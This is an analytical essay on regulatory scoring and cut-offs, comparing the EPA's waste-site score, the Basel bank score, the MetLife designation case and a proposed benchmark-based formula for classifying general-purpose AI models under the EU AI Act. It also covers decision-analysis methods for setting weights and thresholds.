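A cut-off based on capacity is reasonable for a first list, because an agency that can handle 400 sites should take the 400 worst. But the agency kept the same cut-off after this reason no longer applied. By the early 1990s the list had more than 1,200 sites, and a site with a score of 28 still got no further federal attention under the programme, though nobody had shown that it was safe.

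Each state may also nominate one site for the list whatever its score, and a federal health advisory can lead to a listing too. These alternatives to the formula limit the damage when it scores a site too low.

#### Does the score track danger?

Several studies compared the system's scores with fuller risk analyses or the views of expert panels, and found little correlation. The National Academies concluded that the system probably lists many sites it should not and leaves out many it should include. The comparison is not quite fair, since the fuller analyses were uncertain and one considered only human health. The studies also tested the version from before 1990. Still, they were the only evidence available on whether the score measures what it is supposed to.

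The review found several causes. In the air pathway, assessors count the mobility of some particles twice. They score each pathway on its single most hazardous substance, so a site with thirty hazardous substances can score the same as a site with one. They also choose that substance without considering how much is present, so a trace of something very toxic can outrank tonnes of something slightly less toxic.

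Missing data generally lowers a site's score. More sampling can find more contamination, but it cannot remove points for what earlier samples found. The reviewers worried that rich communities could afford more sampling than poor ones. Many assessors stop collecting data once a site has passed 28.50. A site with a score of 30 may therefore be much worse than its score indicates, so the agency cannot safely use the scores to decide which listed site to clean up first.

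Companies can challenge a listing in court, but a published formula gives the agency a good defence. In *US Magnesium, LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a company disputed how the agency combined several sources of waste into one score, and the court sided with the agency on that point.

### Banks: five equal categories

The failure of a very large bank can damage banks in other countries. Since 2011 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, has used a score to identify "global systemically important banks", which must hold extra capital to absorb losses.

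The score has five categories, each worth 20%:

- size
- interconnectedness, meaning what the bank owes to other financial firms and is owed by them
- substitutability, meaning how hard it would be for others to take over services such as payments
- complexity
- business across borders

Supervisors measure these with 13 indicators, nearly all of them amounts of money. For each indicator, they divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks and multiply by 10,000, so a bank with 2% of the total gets 200 points. They average the indicators within each category, sometimes with unequal weights, and then average the five categories.

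Suppose a bank scores 200 points for size, 150 for interconnectedness, 50 for substitutability, 100 for complexity and 200 for cross-border business. Its average is 140, which is above the cut-off of 130, so the answer is yes.

The Committee first drew the line by looking for clusters in the banks' scores, and later fixed it at 130. Like 28.50, it separates the top of a ranking from the rest and does not correspond to a known chance of a crisis. The scores are also relative, so if every bank in the sample doubled its business, each bank's share and score would stay the same, although the financial system might have become much more fragile. The AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models has the same weakness.

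#### Equal weights, unequal influence

The Committee weighted the categories equally for simplicity, but this did not give them equal influence. A few banks dominate services such as holding securities for other investors, so their very large shares in the substitutability category dominated their total scores. The Committee decided that this category was having more effect than it had intended and capped it at 500 points.

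Size has more than a 20% influence for a different reason: the other four categories also partly measure it. If a bank doubles all its business while other banks stay the same, its points roughly double in every category. Parameters, data and computation overlap in a similar way in the AI Act's list.

#### Room for judgment, and graded duties

Supervisors can override the score only in exceptional cases, and they must give an explanation that other countries' supervisors can examine. Two of the 29 banks on the first list, in 2011, were added on their home supervisors' judgment.

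The requirements for a bank above the cut-off also depend on its score. A bank just above 130 must hold extra capital worth 1% of its risk-weighted assets, and this rises in steps to as much as 3.5%. A small error near the cut-off therefore does less harm to the bank or the public than it would if every bank on the list had the same duties, as all models in the AI Act's systemic-risk category do. Banks still have a reason to lower the figures that go into the score, and some do.

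### MetLife and a list without weights

The United States took the opposite approach with insurers and other non-bank financial companies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 set up the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can place a company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's "material financial distress", or its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability. The law lists ten factors for the Council to consider, such as debt, size and links to other firms, plus any other risk-related factor the Council thinks appropriate, but assigns them no weights.

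The Council designated MetLife, a large insurer, in December 2014. MetLife sued, claiming in its brief, among other arguments, that the Council had given too much weight to the company's size and supposed interconnectedness at the expense of the law's other criteria.

In March 2016 the federal judge Rosemary Collyer struck down the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016). She did so on two grounds, which Courthouse News quotes, rather than by reweighing the criteria.

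The first was that the Council had departed from its own published guidance without admitting it. In 2012 it had said it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed the distress and looked only at the consequences. The guidance had also defined a threat to financial stability as damage severe enough to hurt the wider economy, but the Council added up what other firms stood to lose without estimating whether the losses would be that severe. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction", according to American Banker's *Damning Ruling Against FSOC Could Cripple Council*.

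The second ground was that the Council had deliberately ignored what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer relied on a 2015 Supreme Court decision that had faulted the EPA for ignoring costs when it decided to regulate power plants. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew objected that she had overturned the conclusions of experienced regulators.

Her first ground may lead a regulator with an open list to prefer vague guidance if it fears lawsuits. The Council lost partly because it had written down how it would use the criteria. If it had published less, MetLife would have had less to hold it to. But vague guidance is bad for the companies that have to plan around it. It is better to publish the method and follow it, or to announce a change before applying it.

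#### Same list, changing method

MetLife is still the last company the Council has designated, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. The Council stopped defending the designation in 2018, and by the end of the year it had also released the three other companies it had designated this way.

The guidance has since changed between administrations. In 2019, under the first Trump administration, the Council promised to weigh costs against benefits and to assess how likely a company was to fall into distress. It also said it would first try an "activities-based approach", which means regulating a risky activity wherever it occurs instead of singling out a company. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2023) dropped these commitments under President Biden.

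The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), proposed in March 2026, would bring most of them back. The Council voted for the proposal unanimously, according to the U.S. Treasury. Under it, the Council would designate a company only if the activities-based approach cannot or does not deal with the risk, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) explains. Public comments were due by 14 May. The Council discussed designations again in July, according to Newsroom America, so the 2023 guidance may no longer apply.

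The list of criteria in the law stayed the same, but three administrations applied it under different rules, so a company that qualified under one might not have qualified under the next. The Basel scoring method has also been revised, but a bank can calculate how each revision affects its score.

### AI models: a score from four tests

For AI models, the most developed formula comes from a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine the results of standard tests into one number. Their example uses four:

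- MMLU-Pro: exam questions from many subjects, with ten possible answers each
- GPQA-diamond: science questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5: the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics
- HumanEval: short programming tasks

Let *t*₁ to *t*₄ be a model's results on these tests, in the order listed, each written as a fraction between 0 and 1. The formula is then

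score = 2.60*t*₁ + 3.27*t*₂ + 2.30*t*₃ + 1.98*t*₄ − 5.25

A score of zero is the average of the 33 models in the study. The regulator chooses a reference model, and that model's score is the cut-off. The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example, with data from February 2025.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH | HumanEval | Score | At or above GPT-4o? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.107 | yes |
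| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.827 | yes |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.993 | yes |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.942 | no |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.523 | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.658 | no |

Mistral Large misses the cut-off by 0.051. It would have passed with another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond, which is about three more correct answers out of 198. A model's result can easily vary by that much from one run to the next, which is why Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend averaging three runs of the test.

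Rounding matters at this scale too. With the coefficients as printed, GPT-4o scores about 0.98, which is below its own cut-off of 0.99. A regulator would have to publish the coefficients to more decimal places.

#### How the data set the weights

Hobbhahn and colleagues calculated the weights rather than choosing them. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that summarises many correlated measurements with a few numbers. The calculation has three steps.

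1. For each test, subtract the average result of the 33 models and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results are spread. All four tests are then on the same scale.
2. Find the weighted sum of the four results that differs most between models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always give bigger differences.
3. Use that sum, called the first principal component, as the score.

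The method gives more weight to a test whose results tend to rise and fall with the others. If every pair of tests had the same positive correlation, the weights would be equal. The real data come close to this, so the weights are similar, with MMLU-Pro getting 26.4% of the total, GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 25.1% each, and HumanEval 23.3%.

The coefficients in the formula look less equal because they also undo the first step. Models' scores varied less on GPQA-diamond than on HumanEval, so one percentage point on GPQA-diamond is a bigger difference relative to the spread of scores and gets a larger coefficient.

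Because the weights are so close to equal, the statistics add little. Hobbhahn and colleagues say this too and offer a simpler version that either gives each test a quarter of the weight or lets the regulator set the weights. I expect most regulators would prefer the simpler version because they could explain it in a sentence.

Neither version's weights measure danger. If a test of knowledge about biological weapons had little correlation with the other tests, principal component analysis would give it a small weight, even if the regulator cared about it most. The weights still determine the result in close cases. Mistral Large did better than GPT-4o at mathematics and worse on the other three tests, so doubling the weight on mathematics would put it ahead of GPT-4o.

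#### Choosing the reference model

The choice of reference model matters more than the weights. Nine of the 33 models get a yes when the cut-off is GPT-4o, but only two do when it is o1-preview, a stronger OpenAI model. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the regulator, as a question of law, policy and risk. They add that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference by July 2025.

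The score and the Act's presumption about computation can also give different results. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold of 10^25, but it scores below GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 scores far above GPT-4o, although its training took only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual approximation. If the aim is to find the most capable models, the tests clearly did better than computation for this pair.

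#### A failed test run

DeepSeek-R1 was one of the strongest models of early 2025, yet it ranked 31st out of 33. Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that it kept running out of tokens before answering. The formula counted these unfinished answers as wrong.

They noticed because they knew the model's reputation. Other errors are easier to miss. In their data, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scores 73% on the hardest mathematics problems, against 48% for GPT-4o, which is almost certainly a mistake. The study presents its data as a proof of concept with known failures, so these errors do not discredit the method, but they show why someone has to check the inputs before regulators use a formula to decide a real case.

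A second part of the proposal would make such failures harder to catch. To save money, it would reject any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro without further tests, and it would set minimum scores for the next two tests as well. In the February 2025 data, the first minimum alone would have excluded 19 of the 33 models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none of the nine that reached GPT-4o's score.

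When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed any one of the four tests and recalculated the scores, only about 4% of the pairs of models changed places. The ranking as a whole therefore seems stable, but a regulator cares most about the pairs on either side of the cut-off.

#### Tests wear out

A model that answers everything correctly scores 4.90, and a model ten times as capable would score the same. Once several models score close to the maximum, a test can no longer separate them. Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a test when the three best models are within one percentage point of its maximum. In February 2025 o3-mini already scored 97% on HumanEval, and the frontier models of late 2026 are far stronger.

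They therefore recommend updating the tests, the cut-off and the instructions every six months. They also suggest adding tests with longer programming and machine-learning tasks. Each update makes the score more relevant but harder to compare with earlier ones. Regular updates also take away part of a formula's main advantage for developers, who could not be sure that a model that passes today will still pass when they release it.

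### Capability is not risk

The formula measures only general capability. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying models under the Act. The score does not account for users, safeguards or access to tools. A specialist like Model A could be excellent at hacking and still score low because it is mediocre at everything else, and the tests cannot be run on ESM3, the protein model. Recital 111, in the European Commission's text, says that benchmarks should strongly predict systemic risk as well as capability, but nobody has shown that this score predicts risk.

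Two companion studies try to fill the gap. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Companies with enough users, probably thousands, would report monthly figures for each model to the regulator, which would add them up. Reach might start to count once a model has millions of users.

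Their main concern is bias. A chatbot that slightly favours one side of a political question may have little effect on any one person but could shift public opinion if millions use it. They accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but think this milder kind of harm is almost certainly happening already. They also reject downloads and surveys as measures, because downloads do not show use and most people do not know which version of a model they are using.

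Röttger and colleagues leave the exact thresholds open because nobody has the data. They suggest collecting reports for several months and then setting a threshold that captures only the most widely used models. The EPA arrived at 28.50 in much the same way. Like the EPA's cut-off, such a threshold would identify the top of a list without showing that the models below it are harmless.

The other study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), proposes tests of harmful behaviour, such as helping with cyberattacks or manipulating users. Every model would take cheap tests of capability, manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored high enough on capability, or that companies meant to use in sensitive areas such as medicine, would then take more expensive tests of specific dangers. Vanschoren concedes that many of these tests are immature, especially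 those for manipulation and loss of control.

Together the three studies would give a regulator much better ratings for capability, reach and harmful behaviour, but no rule for combining them. Vanschoren wants a "combination" of capability and safety results, and Röttger and colleagues treat reach as one criterion among others, so an official with all three results would still have to make an overall assessment.

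The Joint Research Centre published the studies in October 2025 and expected them to inform policy. Outside experts wrote them, and they do not represent the Commission's position. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted any of the three proposals.

### Faults that scores share

Double counting appears in all three formulas. The waste score counts some particles' mobility twice, the bank score counts size several times, and the AI score rests on four tests that largely measure the same general ability. The overlap is deliberate in the AI score, which is meant to capture general ability. In a risk score it would be a fault, because the overlapping criteria would leave the others too little weight.

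Arithmetic on ordinal ratings is a smaller problem here than in most scoring systems, because the inputs are mainly measurements. But a formula can lose some of the information in those measurements. The EPA's system sorts toxicity into steps of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so two substances with nearly the same toxicity get values that differ tenfold if they fall on either side of a boundary. The AI formula treats a rise in a test score from 50% to 55% as equal to a rise from 90% to 95%, though the second may take a much bigger improvement in the model.

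#### Cox on risk matrices

The best-known criticism of qualitative scoring is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, which the risk analyst Tony Cox published in 2008. A risk matrix is a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a colour, typically green, yellow or red.

Cox started from the modest requirement that every risk in a red cell should have a higher expected harm (probability times severity) than every risk in a green cell. He proved that no red cell can then share an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell and a red cell both cover severities from 0.4 to 0.6, and the green cell covers probabilities just below 50% and the red cell those just above. A risk with a probability of 51% and a severity of 0.4 is red, with an expected harm of about 0.20. A risk with a probability of 49% and a severity of 0.6 is green, but its expected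 harm is higher, at about 0.29.

Cox added two conditions, that colours change gradually and that equal risks are treated equally, and showed that a matrix with three or more colours must then be green along its whole lowest row and column. The lowest band of probability includes almost impossible risks, whose expected harm is close to zero however severe they are. A designer who wants to colour an unlikely catastrophe red has to give up one of the conditions. This may be the right choice, for the same reason that a regulator might want a veto for severe harms.

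His most striking result concerns risks whose probability falls as severity rises. Suppose a matrix divides probability and severity into two bands each, split at 0.5. It rates a risk "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if only one is above. Suppose also that the two values add up to 0.75 for every risk.

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Matrix rating | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
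| P | 0.60 | 0.15 | medium | 0.09 |
| Q | 0.40 | 0.35 | low | 0.14 |

Every "medium" risk on this line has lower expected harm than every "low" one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate. AI regulators could face this pattern if the most harmful uses of a model are also the rarest.

### What defenders reply

Supporters of the waste-site score say critics hold it to the wrong standard. Congress asked for the greatest accuracy that cheap, early information allows, and did not require a full risk assessment. The National Academies report that supporters also value simplicity, because it makes scoring consistent and lets non-experts check the result. The argument from simplicity weakened after 1990, when the revised system became too complicated to teach in a workshop for local residents. The reviewers argued that once a score takes nearly as much work as a proper risk assessment,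 the agency should do the assessment instead.

Defenders of risk matrices can point to the limits of Cox's proofs. A matrix does much better when probability and severity rise together, and Cox recommended caution and careful explanation rather than abolition. He also judges matrices by expected harm, a standard that a regulator worried about catastrophes may reasonably reject.

The most persuasive defence of scores is that an official who makes an overall assessment instead can also double count, misread a scale or draw an arbitrary line, and nobody else will be able to find the mistake. Critics needed the EPA's published formula to show that the agency had counted mobility twice. In most studies where predictions could be checked, formulas did at least as well as experts, although the waste-site score's poor record shows that a particular formula can still be bad.

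These replies work best when a high score leads to closer review and a low score does not rule it out. The Basel score comes close to this, because supervisors can add a bank that scores below the cut-off. The AI proposal does the opposite, because a model that scores below the minimum on the first, low-effort test gets a no without further review.

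## Decision analysis and structured judgment

The Basel Committee weighted its categories equally for simplicity, and the EPA set its cut-off to get a list of the right length. Decision analysis tries to derive defensible weights and cut-offs from the trade-offs a decision-maker would accept and the mistakes she most wants to avoid. Some of its methods calculate the answer, while others only organise the evidence for people to decide.

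### Weights that come from trade-offs

The best-known method is multi-attribute value analysis. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written mainly for British civil servants, describes a version that works for a list of criteria like the AI Act's.

The analyst first defines the top and bottom of each scale. For reach, 0 might mean 10,000 users and 4 might mean 100 million. She then asks how much the steps in between matter. In the guide's example, a phone system for a crisis centre, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value out of 100, but going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. To plot values like these, she asks which level is worth half as much as the top, then which levels are worth a quarter and three quarters as much. An official who thinks the first 10 million users matter as much as the next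 90 million would rate 10 million at 2, halfway up the scale. This answers the old objection to adding ordinal ratings, because the official has now said how much worse "high" is than "medium".

The next step is to check whether adding the ratings makes sense. Adding them requires that the trade-off between any two criteria stay the same whatever the rating on a third, a condition called mutual preferential independence. According to the guide, the warning sign in practice is that someone won't state a preference because "it depends" on another criterion.

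AI models probably fail this test. The number of extra users that an official considers as important as one more point of autonomy may well depend on how capable the model is. A hundred million users may worry her much more if the model is expert at hacking than if it is a weak chatbot, yet a sum gives them the same number of points in both cases. The guide recommends changing the criteria before trying a more complicated formula. For instance, a regulator could replace capability and reach with a single criterion for expected harm. The example below keeps them separate, so its totals are only approximate.

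#### Swing weights

To get the weights, the analyst describes an imaginary model with the lowest rating on every criterion and asks the official which criterion would cause the most concern if it alone rose to the highest rating. That change, or "swing", gets 100 points, and the official rates the other swings against it.

Inexperienced analysts often just ask how important each criterion is. The guide calls this invalid, because people give a high weight to anything called "safety" even when the best and worst cases hardly differ on it. Another British government document, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, calls swing weighting the "critical element" of the method. Asking people to rank the swings before they give numbers also helps, because they repeat their rankings much more reliably than their ratings.

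Suppose an official gives 100 points to capability, 60 to autonomy, 60 to reach, 20 to training scale and 10 to range. The points add up to 250. Model A, the hacking specialist, has ratings of 4, 4, 0, 1 and 1, so its score is

(100 × 4 + 60 × 4 + 60 × 0 + 20 × 1 + 10 × 1) / 250 = 2.68.

A colleague agrees with everything except reach, which she puts at 100. The cut-off is 2.5 for both.

| Model | Ratings | Score with reach at 60 | Score with reach at 100 |
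|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 0, 1, 1 | 2.68 | 2.31 |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2.52 | 2.45 |
| C | 1, 1, 4, 4, 3 | 2.04 | 2.31 |

A and B pass for the first official, and nothing passes for the second.

#### What the regulator learns

The two officials can now see exactly where they disagree. B passes only if the swing in reach is worth 70 points or less, and A only if it is worth 78 or less. The cutoff for C is about 137. The officials can now discuss whether going from 10,000 users to 100 million is at least four fifths as worrying as going from the weakest capability to the strongest, rather than whether reach is "important".

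The analysis also shows that B's result is fragile. Even with reach at 60, B fails if an assessor lowers its rating on range, the criterion with the smallest weight, by one point. A regulator should hesitate to designate B on that score without rechecking the ratings.

In the second column, the popular chatbot, C, still fails even though the colleague cares more about reach, and A and B, which used to pass, now fail too. This happens because the cut-off stayed at 2.5 although the meaning of a score had changed. It would be better to describe a borderline model, one that only just deserves a yes, and use its score as the cut-off. For example, a borderline model with ratings of 3, 3, 1, 2 and 2 scores 2.40 with the first set of weights, so A and B pass as before. With the second set it scores 2.21, so all three models pass, including C, as one would expect when reach matters more.

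The zero on these scales is set by convention, so a score of 2.68 does not mean a third more danger than 2.04. The score also leaves out the official's attitude to risk. She might accept a small but certain harm to avoid a tiny chance of disaster. When the stakes are high and this attitude matters, the guide advises using expected utility, which asks people to choose between lotteries.

### Sorting models against a boundary

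A weighted sum can hide one bad rating because it is compensatory, meaning that good ratings on other criteria can offset the bad one. Figueira, Greco and colleagues (2010), in *Electre Methods*, give an example with two options rated out of 10 on four equally weighted criteria. The first is rated 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and the second 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The first scores higher overall, 8.125 to 8.100, although it is only slightly better on three criteria and much worse on the fourth.

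ELECTRE is a family of methods, begun in France in the 1960s, that replaces the sum with something closer to a vote. The version for sorting cases into categories is ELECTRE TRI, which Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, sets out in full. The regulator defines a boundary profile, a list of ratings that marks the edge of the better category. A case enters that category if it passes two tests:

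- It is at least as good as the boundary on enough criteria, which means that their combined weights reach a set majority.
- It is not unacceptably worse than the boundary on any criterion. If it is, that criterion vetoes entry.

The veto keeps cases out of the better category, so for AI models the better category should be "no need to designate". If the regulator made "designate" the better category instead, the veto could only prevent a model's designation on the basis of one very low rating.

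Suppose the boundary is a rating of 2 on every criterion. The voting weights are 30% for capability, 20% each for autonomy and reach, and 15% each for training scale and range. A model is not designated if it rates 2 or below on criteria that together carry at least half the weight, unless its capability rating is more than one point above the boundary.

| Model | Criteria at 2 or below | Combined weight | Capability veto? | Designate? |
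|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | reach, training scale, range | 50% | yes | yes |
| B | autonomy, reach | 40% | no | yes |
| C | capability, autonomy | 50% | no | no |

Without the veto, A would have escaped designation because it has few users and was cheap to train. A and C only just reach the required majority of 50%, and if the regulator required 60% instead, it would designate all three.

#### Shades of agreement

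The full method is more gradual. A criterion on which the case falls slightly short of the boundary can still give part of its vote, and an objection grows stronger as the shortfall grows. Let *C* be the share of the vote in favour and *D* the strength of an objection, both between 0 and 1. For each objection stronger than *C*, the method multiplies *C* by (1 − *D*) / (1 − *C*), and it ignores the rest. An objection of strength 1 therefore reduces the result to zero, which is a complete veto. With 60% of the vote in favour and one objection of strength 0.8, the result is 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.3, which is too low for any usual majority.

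These refinements are useful when ratings are uncertain, because a tiny change in a measurement no longer flips a vote. But someone has to choose the numbers, and by Ersek Uyanık's count, a full model with seven criteria and two categories needs 36. She warns against asking officials for the numbers directly, because people can't say what a weight means apart from the method that uses it. It is better to ask them to sort cases, for example by asking whether they would designate a model that is high on capability and autonomy and low on everything else.

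The officials' answers may not fit any set of weights. Suppose they say that capability and autonomy together justify a yes, and so do reach and range, but no other pair does. Each of these two pairs must then meet the required majority, so the four weights add up to at least twice that majority. But capability with reach, and autonomy with range, both fall short, so the same four weights must also add up to less than twice the majority, which is a contradiction. The regulator then has to list the combinations that justify a yes. Four criteria allow 168 possible lists, which is manageable, but seven allow more than two trillion.

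#### When it suits

Figueira and colleagues recommend ELECTRE when some criteria are qualitative, when the criteria use unrelated scales, and when good results on some criteria should not make up for a bad result on another. The AI Act's list of criteria meets all three conditions. Unlike the ELECTRE methods that rank cases, ELECTRE TRI compares each case only with a boundary set by the regulator, so a rival's new model can't change the result for an existing model unless the regulator moves that boundary.

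ELECTRE TRI produces no score, so it doesn't show how far a model is from the boundary overall, and it is harder to explain than a sum. If officials would accept less capability in exchange for less reach, they are making a trade-off and should use swing weights. I would use the simple version of ELECTRE TRI, mainly for its veto.

### A cut-off from the cost of mistakes

Neither method estimates how likely a model is to be dangerous, so neither can show how cautious the regulator should be. The right level of caution depends on the loss from a false yes, *F*, and from a missed yes, *M*. As in the earlier arithmetic, yes has the lower expected loss when the probability of danger, *p*, is above *F* / (*F* + *M*).

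The formula also works in reverse. A person who requires a probability of at least *p* before saying yes is acting as if *M* were (1 − *p*) / *p* times *F*.

| Standard of proof | Yes if the probability is above | Implied cost of a miss, compared with a false yes |
|---|---|---|
| Tests have shown the danger | 90% | one ninth |
| More likely than not | 50% | the same |
| Serious possibility | 10% | 9 times |
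| We cannot rule it out | 5% | 19 times |

This is why "cannot rule out", which can sound like an admission of ignorance, is a reasonable standard for anyone who thinks a missed danger is about twenty times as bad as unnecessary safeguards. A company that waits for proof is acting as though a false alarm were nine times as bad as a missed danger, which few companies would say openly. Taken literally, though, the phrase applies to every danger, because nothing can be ruled out completely, so a company that uses it should state the probability it has in mind.

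The right cut-off also depends on what a yes leads to. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that it had met the Critical threshold, so *F*, the loss from a wrong yes, was fairly small, and a low cut-off was easy to justify. If a yes meant abandoning the model, *F* would be far higher. Because a company bears most of *F* but only part of *M*, a cut-off based on its own losses will be too high for everyone else.

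### When more evidence is worth the wait

A regulator that is unsure can say yes, say no, or ask for another test. The test is worth doing only if some result would change the answer, and its value is how much it reduces the expected loss from a wrong decision.

Suppose a false yes costs €10 million and a missed yes €90 million, so the cut-off for saying yes is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. The regulator thinks the chance is 30%. Saying yes now has an expected cost of €7 million, against €27 million for saying no, so the regulator should say yes. A perfect test would remove the whole €7 million, so no test could be worth more than that.

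Now consider a real test, which catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. After a negative result, the chance of danger falls from 30% to about 5%. That is below the 10% cut-off, so the regulator switches to no. The expected cost of error is now:

- missed dangers: 0.3 × 0.1 × €90 million = €2.7 million
- false alarms: 0.7 × 0.2 × €10 million = €1.4 million

The total is €4.1 million, so the test saves €2.9 million. The regulator should pay for the test if the fee and the cost of delay come to less than that.

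If the test catches only 70% of dangerous models, a negative result leaves a 14% chance of danger. The regulator would still say yes, so the test has no value for this decision. Even the better test has no value if the model starts with a 1% chance of being dangerous, because a positive result raises that chance to only about 4% and the answer stays no.

This is a useful check on long test reports. To rule out a danger, a company needs tests that dangerous models rarely pass, and ten weak tests that fail for the same reason may be no better than one. Waiting also leaves the public exposed unless the company adds safeguards in the meantime, as OpenAI did with Astra.

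### Putting probabilities on AI risk

Decision analysis needs a probability, and AI companies seldom publish one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk and don't state what likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises considering several criteria together when single measures are hard to quantify. That is sensible, but it leaves open how to combine the criteria.

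The most complete attempt to do better is for cyberattacks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the harm from each type of attack as

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

The harm an AI model adds is the difference between the estimated harm with the model and without it. An attacker has to complete every step of an attack, so the chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. If an attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attack works about 6% of the time. If a model raises each chance to 60%, the attack works about 13% of the time, so modest help at every step roughly doubles the chance of success. The formula is different when an attacker needs only one of several ways in. With a 30% chance of getting in by a fraudulent email and a 20% chance through a software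 flaw, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%.

The last multiplier depends on how the company releases the model. It is 1 for public access through the company's own service and lower for access limited to selected users. It may be higher than 1 for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove its safeguards.

Outsiders can use expected harm as a common unit to compare thresholds that companies word differently. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is about added harm, OpenAI's are about what a model can do, and Anthropic dropped its undecided cyber category from its policy in February 2026. One model could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

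The model's numbers are still weak. Anterola and colleagues describe their success rates, attack volumes and release multipliers as their own illustrative guesses. They gave no figures for biological weapons because they found the evidence too thin to support any. I think leaving those figures out was right, and it is also useful because the gaps show what researchers need to measure.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks for the same purpose. These are diagrams of linked events, where each event's probability depends on its causes. A new test result changes the probabilities of all the events connected to it. This would help with overlapping evidence, which a sum counts twice, but someone still has to supply the probabilities.

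#### Asking experts

When data are missing, analysts use a fixed procedure to get estimates from experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert studies the evidence and privately gives a range, a best guess and a level of confidence in the range. The group then discusses its differences, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates. Asking for the range before the best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence.

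*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of a similar approach. Experts saw which tasks a model could solve on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and estimated how much such a model would help a real attacker. In an illustration, an expert learns that the model can solve a particular task and raises the estimated chance of creating working malware by 5%. Murray and colleagues call the approach promising but in need of improvement. It shows how experts get from benchmark results to an estimate of harm, which a company's overall assessment does not show.

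For broader risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to estimate the probability that each risk would cause each level of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over five years. The levels came with detailed descriptions of deaths, damage and financial loss, so that experts were more likely to mean the same thing by "severe".

The best evidence that the procedure improves accuracy comes from a test of IDEA that Victoria Hemming and colleagues reported in 2018. In it, 76 people predicted 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, and their predictions could be checked once the measurements were taken. Pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and the discussion round improved them further. Nobody can yet check the AI estimates this way, because they are about attacks that have not happened. I expect them to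 be considerably less accurate than the reef estimates, which could draw on years of past measurements.

### Rating first and judging last

Other methods keep the final decision as a human judgment but control what happens before it.

#### The mediating assessments protocol

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony designed a protocol for large one-off decisions such as buying a company. They explain in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that they modelled it on research into job interviews, where interviewers who form one general impression of a candidate tend to judge badly. Principus' summary of the article, published under the same title, lists three core elements: the organisation defines the assessments in advance, people make each one independently and from facts, and nobody makes the final evaluation until every assessment is complete.

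In the decision meeting, members consider one criterion at a time. They write down their own ratings, discuss them and then rate again. They consider the case as a whole only after they have rated the criteria, and they may then use intuition. Kahneman said in an interview in the NZ Herald that an essential purpose was to "delay intuition".

The Commission could have the AI Act's seven criteria rated independently by giving each one to a different official, who would not see the other ratings. In the trademark opinions, judges tended to find that the minor criteria favored the side that won. An official who rates data quality without knowing the capability score can't adjust the rating to match it, so agreement among all seven ratings would be informative.

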